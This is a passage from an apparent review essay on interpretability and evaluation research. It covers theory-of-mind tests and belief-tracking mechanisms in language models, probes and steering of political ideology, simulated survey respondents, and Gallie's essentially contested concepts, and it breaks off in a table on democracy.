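Later models do much better on short stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), models that reason before answering scored almost perfectly on variations of the Sally and Anne story and on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. However, the variations kept the structure of the original story, which probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

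Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 matched adults on questions about what one person thinks another believes. It did better than adults on questions with six nested levels of belief.

Adversarial stories are much harder. A method called ExploreToM generates stories by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things, and looks for ones that a model gets wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites accuracies on these stories of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The scores are this low partly because the method searches for failures, and both models date from 2024. Sahin and colleagues also point out that adults in the study by Strachan and colleagues sometimes failed altered stories too, so such failures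 alone may not distinguish models from people.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models remain below human level on tests with longer chains of events, more characters and dialogue. Their scores rose substantially when a separate program kept track of the events. The models had apparently lost track of what happened, so they could not work out who knew about it. Some of their failures may therefore have little to do with understanding beliefs.

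Language models also have trouble with Decrypto, a game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know. In a 2026 study that Sahin and colleagues cite, the models did worse than both people and simple programs that used word embeddings.

### What base models do with the wine story

Most of these results come from post-trained models, but Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, including many base models. They checked whether "garage" was more probable than "fridge" when David was away and less probable when he was there. What the character had seen made a statistically significant difference in 14 models. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for chance, while the best models reached 74.5% and people 82.7%. The base model OLMo 2 13B was among the best. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about eight percentage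 points, while post-training had no clear effect.

Models and people also chose the old place more often when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the". This effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models, while the effect of what David had seen was larger in people than in any of the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often introduces uncertain or false claims, which a model could learn from patterns of words. To work out what David knows, it has to combine several events.

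### Reading two points of view

Zhu and colleagues looked for representations of beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head to predict whether the statement about the milk was true from Noor's point of view. A second set of probes predicted whether it was true for a reader who knows everything.

Many heads allowed accurate predictions for the reader. Most were no better than chance for Noor, but some in the middle layers exceeded 80% for her. A linear probe on averaged word vectors could reach at most 75%. The margin is small, though, and selecting the best of about a thousand heads somewhat overstates their accuracy.

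The researchers then steered the model in the direction for "true for the character but false in reality". They did the same with DeepSeek-7B, another post-trained model. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the character's belief, and how often they got both versions of a story right.

| | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
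| Mistral, unsteered | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random directions had almost no effect. In Mistral, steering nearly doubled the share of stories with both answers right, so the model must have had information that it wasn't using well. In DeepSeek, that share hardly changed, and steering may just have made the model more likely to give the outdated answer.

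### How a model looks up what Carla believes

A probe can show that a model represents a character's belief, but not how the model arrives at it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 80 layers. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Nobody can see into the containers. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

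1. The model labels things by their order. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Bob" and "bottle" contain a label for the first character and the first object, and those at "Carla" and "cup" a label for the second.
2. It links the labels to the drinks. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" contains copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, as well as a label for "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their labels to the last position of the prompt. Attention finds the drink with matching labels and brings back "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
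4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second drink" to find the word itself, and the model answers "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half attached to the coat and the other kept by the owner. This suits a model that reads a story before the question, because it doesn't have to work out every possible answer in advance.

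### Swapping activations between stories

The evidence for these steps comes from copying activations from one story into another. In the other story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with a different drink. The answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink.

When the researchers copied the activation at the last position after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activation already contained the word by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52 instead, the model output "beer". This is wrong in both stories, but the mechanism predicts it, because the copied activation encoded only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

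The researchers also swapped the labels while keeping the words. They took the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from a version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. This gave "beer" the labels that had belonged to "coffee", and the model answered that Carla's cup contained beer. The swap worked best in layers 33 to 38.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds that Carla cannot observe Bob's actions, the right answer to what she believes the bottle contains is "unknown". Copying activations from a story in which she can observe him changes the answer to "beer". In layers 10 to 23, replacing the activations at the sentence about what she can see is enough, and after layer 31, replacing those at the question and answer positions is enough. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changes only if both sets are replaced.

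These stories are simple, and nobody in them is mistaken. Carla has no belief about the bottle unless she sees Bob fill it. The prompt also includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they do or observe, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same mechanism in stories that do include false beliefs, but different directions carried the information. None of the models they tested could reliably take account of who saw whom when there were three characters.

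Base models did worse on the task than their post-trained versions, especially when the story said who could see whom:

| | Accuracy without sentences about seeing | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 96% | 91% |

Base models often have trouble with instructions, so these scores may underestimate what they learned in pretraining.

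### The four tests in base models

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, avoided this problem by having base models complete sentences. In one text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The text ends with "Carol thinks the cup is", and the correct next word is "blue". Models with 3 billion parameters failed or relied on the order of events, while three models with 7 billion completed the text correctly in either order.

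Swapping "Anna" and "Ben" in the sentence about what Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases and Mistral-7B's in 99.5%. The two versions contain exactly the same words, so a static baseline can do no better than chance. Tests that change the meaning but keep the same words can't get much stricter than this.

To test new kinds of examples, Steele and colleagues compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to infer from what someone saw. They found a small part of the activation that controls the model's answers about stated beliefs. In base models, this part had 74% to 97% as much control over answers about inferred beliefs, and results were similar in the other direction, from inferred to stated beliefs.

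The causal test used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After a few examples, base models answered correctly about both Anna's belief and the real colour. The researchers then took a question about the cup's real colour and replaced part of the activation at its end with activation from a question about someone's belief in another text, which involved a different object and colour. The model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and never gave the colour from the other text. The copied part therefore carried something like "answer according to the belief", but not the content of the belief. Removing this part from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

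Base models thus pass versions of all four tests on these short texts. Their remaining failures may be partly due to how they are prompted. When asked what Anna thinks Ben believes, Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time as a base model and 94% after post-training. But the base model reached 99% when the prompt set out the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it.

### A story template or a notion of belief

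The models might still have learned a template, such as "when someone misses a change, give the old value". *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to animal research, where scientists rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one.

To track a belief, a model only needs to attach a value to a character and leave it unchanged when the character misses a change. A notion of belief also includes that people form beliefs by seeing things, hearing about them and drawing conclusions, and that they act on those beliefs to get what they want.

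Sahin and colleagues tested whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct stories in which someone photographs a food truck before it moves. The photograph shows the old location, but it has no beliefs. They also gave it Python code. After "b = a.copy()", changing the list a leaves b unchanged, like a character who misses the change. After "b = a", both names refer to the same list, so changing a also changes b.

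Many of the same attention heads mattered in all three tasks. The researchers computed a direction for "out of date" from each task and added each one while the model answered questions about beliefs. The photograph direction had 111% of the effect of the belief direction, and the code direction had 75%. The belief direction transferred less well to the other tasks. It had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction on questions about photographs, and 36% of the effect of the code direction on questions about code.

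This is good evidence that the models are not relying on a memorised story about Sally and Anne, because the code contains no characters or hiding places. But it also suggests that the mechanism handles any record that may no longer match the world, not only beliefs. In people, by contrast, a region near the back of the right side of the brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The models may have other mechanisms specific to beliefs, which the experiment could not rule out. Both models were post-trained, so the experiment also does not show whether pretraining produced the shared heads.

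Tasks that link belief to action are a better test of the richer notion, because photographs don't act. Zhu and colleagues report GPT-4's scores on three such tasks, counting a story only if the model got both versions right. GPT-4 scored 97% when inferring a belief from what a character saw and 79% when predicting what the character would do, but only 40% when inferring the belief from what the character did. Guessing would give 25%. Steering Mistral along the direction that Zhu and colleagues found for the easiest task also raised its scores on the other two, but only by six or seven percentage points.

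Sahin and colleagues suggest a case that would further separate the two possibilities. Alice sees someone move an object, and later someone tells her, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. A model that only checks whether she missed the move would answer that she thinks the object is in the new place. A model with a fuller notion of belief would also take into account whether Alice trusts what she saw more than what she heard.

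## The perspectives of political and social groups

Two people can know the same facts and still write about them differently. When a city raises its minimum wage, one resident may write about protecting workers and another about the burden on small businesses. Knowing how each resident relates wages to fairness, business and government helps to predict what they will write, but keeping track of what they have seen doesn't.

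### Opinions, perspectives, personas and stereotypes

An opinion is a position on one question, such as whether the city should raise the minimum wage. A perspective is a way of relating and evaluating concepts that a person or group applies to many topics. Someone who sees government mainly as protection tends to write about wages, food safety and rents in similar terms, so their views on one topic help predict their views on the others. People can share an opinion without sharing a perspective. For example, one person may support nuclear power because they care about the climate, and another because they want to rely less on foreign fuel.

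A persona belongs to a single speaker. A blunt farmer and a polite accountant have different personas, but they may have the same perspective on taxes and the police.

People outside a group often hold stereotypes about it. A stereotype of conservatives, for example, may reflect how their opponents imagine they see the world rather than how they actually see it. Text contains plenty of both conservatives' own perspective and stereotypes of them, and the two often lead to the same answer on a simple question. A model that gives a typically conservative answer may therefore have learned either.

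### Predicting how lawmakers vote

Kim and colleagues looked for political perspective in the activations of three post-trained models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Their data covered 552 US lawmakers who held office between 2019 and 2021. Each lawmaker has a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. Scores range from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative, and lawmakers who usually vote together get similar scores.

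The researchers asked the model for a statement by each lawmaker and started the answer with "In 2019, [politician's name] said that". They saved the output of every attention head at that point, before the model had generated any text. Llama has 1,024 heads, and the researchers fitted a separate linear probe to each. They fitted the probes on half of the lawmakers, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

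They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the lawmakers in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is random. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these figures to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. When they shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the best heads reached only about 0.15. Overall, more flexible probes did no better than linear ones.

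### Party or position

Party membership alone could produce a rank correlation of 0.85, even without detailed knowledge of individual lawmakers. Suppose a Congress has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and every Republican votes more conservatively than every Democrat, which is close to the real situation. A predictor that gives all Republicans one score and all Democrats another then has a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with the true order. This is slightly better than the best single heads, even though the predictor can't distinguish between members of the same party.

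That comparison is a little unfair to the probes, which give every lawmaker a different score and lose points for each mistake within a party. For a probe that sorts the parties perfectly, the rank correlation works out as

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25 × (average rank correlation within the two parties)

The probe would score 0.75 if it ordered the members of each party at random, and 0.5 even if it reversed their order in both parties. A score of 0.85 requires a correlation of about 0.4 within the parties. The results are therefore compatible with a moderate ability to order members of the same party, but Kim and colleagues don't report the within-party correlations needed to confirm this.

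A correlation can be high across a whole population but very weak within each group. In *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images* (2019), a program rated the ideology of members of Congress using only the pictures they posted. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with their voting scores overall, but 0.26 among Democrats and 0.23 among Republicans.

Language models can distinguish politicians' positions, at least in what they write. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) had ChatGPT compare US senators two at a time. A scale built from its answers had a correlation of 0.967 with scores based on the senators' votes, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. So ChatGPT had information about differences within each party. It may have learned this from articles that call one senator a moderate and another a firebrand.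 Such articles would also place the senators' names near different words.

### What the name alone reveals

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with three post-trained models and added a control prompt that asked the model to reverse the letters of the politician's name, a task unrelated to politics. Nourji also tested the models on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The table shows the rank correlation for the best head.

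| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawmakers, asked for a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US lawmakers, asked to reverse the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European lawmakers, asked for a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Most of the result remains when the model is only asked to spell a name backwards. The figures in the middle row are close to what a probe would score if it recognised only each politician's party. Scores are higher with the political prompt, which could reflect finer detail about the politician or a clearer signal of the party.

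The age of the data doesn't explain the weaker European result, because US lawmakers from the same years scored between 0.798 and 0.874. Nourji suggests that English text mentions European lawmakers less often, and that European politics may not fit the American scale. Sorting people into two camps also helps a probe less when a parliament has many parties. The same heads tended to do best for both parliaments, so the models probably don't handle European politics entirely separately.

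If most of the information comes from the name, a static embedding might contain it too. No one appears to have run the same probes on static vectors for the 552 names, but there are reasons to expect them to do well. Kozlowski and colleagues placed the names of presidents and presidential candidates along a liberal–conservative axis in an embedding of news text. According to *L(u)PIN* (2024), Rheault and Cochrane trained vectors for party labels together with the words of political texts, and the parties' positions agreed with voting scores and expert surveys. Names of Republicans presumably appear near "Republican" often enough for a static vector to identify their party. Without that comparison, the lawmaker result is weak evidence that the models have learned anything beyond co-occurrence.

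### From lawmakers to newspapers

To test whether the probes could do more than separate Republican names from Democratic ones, Kim and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to prompts that introduced a report by one of 400 US news outlets. Panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts had already rated the outlets' political slant. The rank correlation between the probes' predictions and these ratings was 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

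This rules out the possibility that the probe merely memorised lawmakers' scores. However, a probe trained on static word vectors might transfer in the same way, since the names of conservative outlets and conservative politicians appear near similar words.

The probes transferred less consistently abroad. For 411 political parties around the world, the correlation for Llama was 0.531. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The probes seem to detect an American or English-speaking idea of left and right.

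### Steering left and right

To test whether the direction affects what the models write, Kim and colleagues added it to the outputs of the most predictive heads while the models wrote short statements on nine issues, such as abortion, gun control and free speech. They varied the strength α from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). Outside this range, most of the text was incoherent. GPT-4o rated the slant of 1,134 statements from 1 to 7. On a sample of 21, its ratings closely matched the average ratings of ten people, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents.

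Increasing the steering strength, α, made the text more conservative in all three models. The correlation between α and slant was 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering worked best for immigration and abortion.

The researchers also gave Llama a list of facts about a nuclear energy law that dates from after its training data ended. The responses from both steered versions were in favor of the law. The reason in the liberal response was that the law helps communities that have suffered environmental damage, and the reason in the conservative response was that it makes the country less dependent on Russia and China. Different reasons for the same opinion are what one would expect if the direction affects perspective.

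Steering worked in layers 1 to 21 of Llama (a correlation of 0.540) but had no effect in layers 22 to 32 (−0.022). This counts against the simpler explanation that the direction makes words such as "equitable" or "security" more likely and the argument follows from those words. If the direction only promoted partisan vocabulary, steering just before the output should work at least as well as steering earlier.

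In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used text instead of names and found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Across 190,491 tweets, it had a 94.5% chance of correctly ranking a random pair of tweets from opposite parties. Steering the model along this direction reversed its stance on some issues, including public health insurance, and sometimes made it invent quotations from real politicians.

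A single direction doesn't capture every aspect of politics. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that directions trained on voting scores also worked for detecting political bias, but less well for simulating how people vote. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, point out that a party can be right-wing on immigration and left-wing on the economy, as people often say of France's National Front. In Llama 3 8B, they found that activations for right-leaning statements about free markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about civil liberties. They therefore used separate directions for the economy, foreign relations, civil rights and social values.

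A perspective is a pattern of relations among concepts, not just a set of positions, so testing for a perspective means measuring how those relations change.

### One sentence of instruction

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) made this measurement in *Persona Perspectives*. They instructed models to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or to "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared the results with two neutral conditions, one with no instruction and one with an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant. They tested eight post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

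Under each of four instructions, the researchers gave the model five short prompts about each of 9,493 common words, such as a request to define the word or give its associations. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of these prompts, three-quarters of the way through the network. They also built 33 semantic axes, such as bad to good, each from ten pairs of opposites. They rebuilt the axes under each instruction, so every word and every axis had four versions.

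The researchers then tested whether words on the liberal side of the liberal–conservative axis also tend to be on the good side of the good–bad axis. The two positions were unrelated with no instruction (r = 0.02) and weakly correlated with the assistant instruction (r = 0.21). Liberal words tended to be on the good side under the liberal instruction (r = 0.75), and conservative words did under the conservative instruction (r = 0.79). This difference between the liberal and conservative instructions appeared about halfway through the network and grew in later layers.

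The relations between the axes also changed. A negative cosine between two axes means that the first pole of one is associated with the second pole of the other.

| Pair of axes | Liberal instruction | Conservative instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative and good–bad | 0.39 | −0.47 | 0.86 |
| Liberal–conservative and us–them | 0.52 | −0.48 | 1.00 |
| Soft–hard and good–bad | 0.02 | −0.29 | 0.31 |
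| Soft–hard and strong–weak | −0.26 | −0.55 | 0.29 |

"Hard" is closer to "good" and "strong" under the conservative instruction than under the liberal one. "Collective" has cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4 with "strong", "successful" and "good" under the liberal instruction, but almost no relation to any of them under the conservative one. "Feminine" leans slightly towards "us" under the liberal instruction, and "masculine" towards "strong" under the conservative one.

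The first two rows show the largest changes but are the least informative. A model could produce them by following the rule that its own side is good, without having learned anything about liberals or conservatives. An instruction to answer as a fan of one of two football teams might have a similar effect on the teams' names. The changes to "hard", "collective" and "masculine" are smaller but harder to explain this way, because the instruction doesn't mention those terms. They fit earlier research in political psychology, which links the divide between American liberals and conservatives to individualism, strictness and gender.

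Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee measured activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies, so the activations may partly reflect the upcoming reply. If the model is about to praise both "liberal" and "honest", the two activations may be similar for that reason. When they instead averaged activations over the whole prompt, excluding the instruction, the pattern of differences was almost the same (r = 0.95), but the differences were about half as large. The upcoming reply may therefore enlarge the differences, but the pattern isn't confined to the last position.

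### Eight models and two piles of partisan text

The 33 axes form 528 pairs, each with a difference like those in the last column of the table. Comparing these differences is a stricter test than comparing the cosines, which would partly agree anyway because "kind" is close to "good" in every model and under every instruction. Subtracting one political condition from the other removes whatever they have in common.

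The differences were very similar across the eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84 over all pairs. The models came from four developers, so a single developer's training method doesn't explain the similarity, though all the models presumably learned from much of the same web text.

To find out whether real liberals and conservatives use words this way, the researchers collected about 69 million tokens each of liberal and conservative text, both drawn from partisan news articles, political podcasts and campaign emails. They trained a separate word2vec model on each collection, built the same 33 axes in both models, and subtracted as before. The resulting differences had an average correlation of 0.64 with those from the eight language models.

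This correlation is high for two such different methods, but the choice of word2vec settings may inflate it, since the researchers chose them after trying several configurations. The liberal–conservative axis may also inflate it, because that axis changes far more than any other and is in 32 of the 528 pairs, and a few large differences can dominate a correlation. The researchers don't report the correlation without those pairs. The agreement among models probably doesn't depend on that axis alone, since soft–hard was also among the four axes that changed most in every Qwen and Gemma model.

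The comparison with word2vec shows that the content of the two perspectives, such as how "hard" relates to "good", resembles what simple counts of word pairs give once someone has separated the liberal text from the conservative text. Co-occurrence within each camp is therefore enough to explain this part of the result.

A single static embedding can't switch between the two camps' perspectives, because it has only one cosine between the liberal–conservative axis and the good–bad axis. The two camps' cosines, 0.39 and −0.47, average −0.04, and the model's cosine with no instruction was close to zero. A language model learns from text that nobody has sorted by camp, but a one-sentence instruction is enough to make it use either camp's set of relations.

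A program could reproduce the main results without inferring anything about a speaker, by storing two static embeddings and choosing between them depending on whether the prompt contains "liberal" or "conservative", so these results alone don't show that the models make such inferences. A harder test would leave out the label. Researchers could give the model a page about gun laws by a conservative who never names a political affiliation, then check whether "collective" and "hard" shift as they do under the instruction. Running this test on a base model would also show whether pretraining is enough, since all eight models were post-trained and post-training rewards following instructions.

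### Perspectives that change the answers

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee also tested whether the changed relations affect the model's answers. They steered Llama along one axis while it judged words on another, for example pushing it towards "soft" while it chose between "good" and "bad". They did this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of axes, with 1,000 words each. Kozlowski and Boutyline had already shown that the cosine between two axes predicts how much steering along one spills over to the other.

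If the instruction changes how the model relates concepts, the spillover should correlate with the cosines from the same political condition. The table shows the correlation between cosine and spillover.

| Cosines taken from | Spillover under liberal instruction | Spillover under conservative instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The same instruction | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The assistant instruction | 0.54 | 0.64 |
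| The opposite instruction | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Cosines from the same condition predict spillover best, as expected, but only by a modest margin, because most relations between concepts are common to both sides. Subtracting one political condition from the other again gives a cleaner test. The differences in cosine predict the differences in spillover with a correlation of 0.69. The same push therefore affects the model's judgements differently depending on the perspective it has adopted, so the changed cosines are unlikely to be a by-product of the prompt with no bearing on those judgements.

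### Simulated survey respondents

A model may relate concepts much as partisan writers do but still misjudge what ordinary members of a group think. Researchers can check this directly against surveys, which record how thousands of people answered the same questions.

Argyle and colleagues (2023) started much of this work with *Out of One, Many*. As Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Argyle's team gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real survey respondents and had it answer in their place. The answers varied with the descriptions in realistic ways, a property the team called "algorithmic fidelity". Researchers now often call the method silicon sampling.

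Santurkar and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Post-trained models were closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and telling a model which group to answer for didn't fully correct this. Base models were closer to the public as a whole.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that the averages of their simulated answers could match those of real people, but the answers varied far too little. They also estimated how answers depend on characteristics such as age or party. Nearly half of these estimates differed significantly from those for real respondents, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. A researcher using the simulated data might conclude, for example, that older people like an institution more when in fact they like it less.

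### Portraits by outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) offer an explanation for some of these failures. Most text doesn't state who wrote it, and when a page mentions that someone is blind or an immigrant, the writer is often somebody else. A model therefore learns what goes with "immigrant" partly from what others write about immigrants. When asked to speak as an immigrant, it may answer the way an outsider imagines an immigrant would. Wang and colleagues found that for some groups, models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote.

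They also found that models make members of a group seem more alike than they are. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites this alongside similar results, such as the finding that models' answers to the World Values Survey vary too little and have a bias that differs by topic. The Pew Research Center, which runs large opinion surveys in the United States, summarizes studies of the method similarly and adds that models have more trouble with Republican views than with Democratic ones.

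A language model can in principle distinguish a group's members from outsiders writing about it, because the surrounding text often reveals the writer's group without naming it. Whether the model uses this ability may depend on the prompt. A prompt that gives only a label, such as "immigrant", resembles a great deal of text by outsiders, while a long first-person account of moving to a new country mostly resembles text by people who have done so.

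### Old questions and new ones

Simulations appear most accurate on questions whose answers have already been published. Neruda and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the age, education, income, region and other details of 3,880 Czech adults, and asked how likely each person was to vote for each party in the 2021 election. The best simulated result was off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points per party, similar to the last opinion polls before the vote. But GPT-4.1 had already learned the actual result. When the researchers asked for it directly, the model's average error was 0.5 points.

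Besides the national result, the simulation produced a pattern in how support for the parties was related. In GPT-4o's answers, people likely to vote for one of the two main opposition alliances were also likely to vote for the other (a correlation of 0.76), and unlikely to vote for the governing party. A separate study of real voters found that about 370,000 people moved from one alliance to the other late in the campaign, and almost none moved between the smaller alliance and the governing party. However, newspapers discussed these blocs at length, so the models' training data may also have included descriptions of them.

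Language models simulate survey answers less accurately when the questions are new. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments with simulated respondents. Their answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, but the error was as large as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The researchers published the report with Verasight, a survey company that has an interest in the result.

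*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment about how Koreans buy instant noodles, whose data is unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models reproduced the broad effects of the experimental conditions. But a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every condition matched the spread in the number of packets people bought better than any model did.

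That baseline shows how much one can achieve without representing the person at all, just as a static embedding serves as a baseline for activations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) applied a similar standard to 37 models that answered as individuals described to them. The best model scored 0.81 on the overall measure of human-likeness, compared with 0.82 for a statistical formula fitted to other people's answers and 0.89 for real answers from the same individuals.

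### How base and post-trained models differ

Many of the disappointing results come from post-trained models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew survey questions about the economy. The models answered for the American public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, high-income people, and Protestants.

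They set the models two tasks. To emulate a group, a model answered many times as an individual member, in free text, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. To estimate a group's views, the model directly stated what percentage would choose each option. The score for both is the total variation distance

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the real share of people who chose option i and qᵢ the model's share. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people chose the four options and the model has 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, the distance is 0.10. This means that 10% of the simulated people would have to change their answers to match the real ones.

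| | Emulating | Estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, post-trained | not tested | 0.142 |

The base models are clearly better than the post-trained ones at answering as members of a group, but on this measure they barely beat a uniform guess of 25% for each option, which would score 0.271. They do better on a second measure, which penalises a near miss, such as "somewhat agree" for "strongly agree", less than a complete reversal. Post-trained models are mostly better at stating percentages. Claude's estimates were the most accurate, although about one answer in seven would still have to change to match the real responses.

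The differences between groups are more informative than the overall error, because a base model that had learned nothing about the groups would give the same answers for all of them. The pairs of groups that differed most in the survey also tended to differ most in the base models, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs. The differences were about 70% as large as in the survey. In post-trained models they were about twice as large as in the survey, with lower rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.59.

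The figure of 70% could arise if a model answered as a member of the named group 70% of the time and as an average American the rest of the time, which would shrink every difference between groups to 70% of its actual size. Errors in sorting the free-text answers could also shrink the differences, and the sorting agreed only moderately with that of a human expert.

One would expect a stereotype to exaggerate. Kang and colleagues saw something similar in conversations about travel plans, where each simulated user had a list of private preferences. When the other person opened by asking how they were, a human and a base model both said they were fine, but a post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe during the pandemic. On average, post-trained models mentioned three to seven times as many preferences per message as base models or people did. They seem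 to display the description they are given, while real people with the same preferences mention them when they are relevant.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a Republican, for example, so the same assistant character affects its portrayal of every group. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that post-training just makes a model's outputs less varied. Less variety within each group could by itself widen the gaps between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, those figures become 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 100.

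The base models' answers follow the real pattern of differences among groups, which is evidence that predicting text taught them something about how the groups' opinions differ. But the study tested economic questions from 2019, mostly for groups defined by politics, and a few words that people associate with each group might be enough to get the pattern roughly right. The study includes no static-embedding baseline. The developers of the strongest models don't release their base versions, so outside researchers can't check whether larger models close the remaining gap.

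## Contested concepts

A survey can record how many people think the minimum wage is fair, but two people who both answer "no" may have different reasons. One may object that the wage doesn't cover a family's rent, and the other that careless workers earn as much as careful ones. They disagree about what makes pay fair, and there is no agreed list of fair wages to settle the disagreement. Researchers therefore need more than a list of correct answers to find out whether a model has the concept of fairness.

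### Gallie's seven conditions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) coined the term for concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes", yet people on every side can support their position with respectable arguments and evidence.

Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary sport, a kind of bowling in which nobody keeps score. The champions are the team that plays best, and there are no official judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin, though every bowler needs some of each. Each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" and try to win others over. They argue partly about how much speed should count.

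The table applies Gallie's conditions to democracy.

| Condition | Democracy |
|---|---|
| The concept credits something with a valued achievement | To call a government democratic is usually to praise it |
| The achievement has several parts | Citizens can remove governments, anyone can reach high office, and people take part in politics at all levels |
| People can rank the parts differently | Some put elections first, others participation |
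| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | People raise or lower their democratic targets as conditions change |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and understands something of their criteria | People use the word both to attack rival views and to defend their own |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Many different movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution |
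| Competition between the sides plausibly helps the achievement to develop | Doubtful, since the competition may also inflame conflicts |

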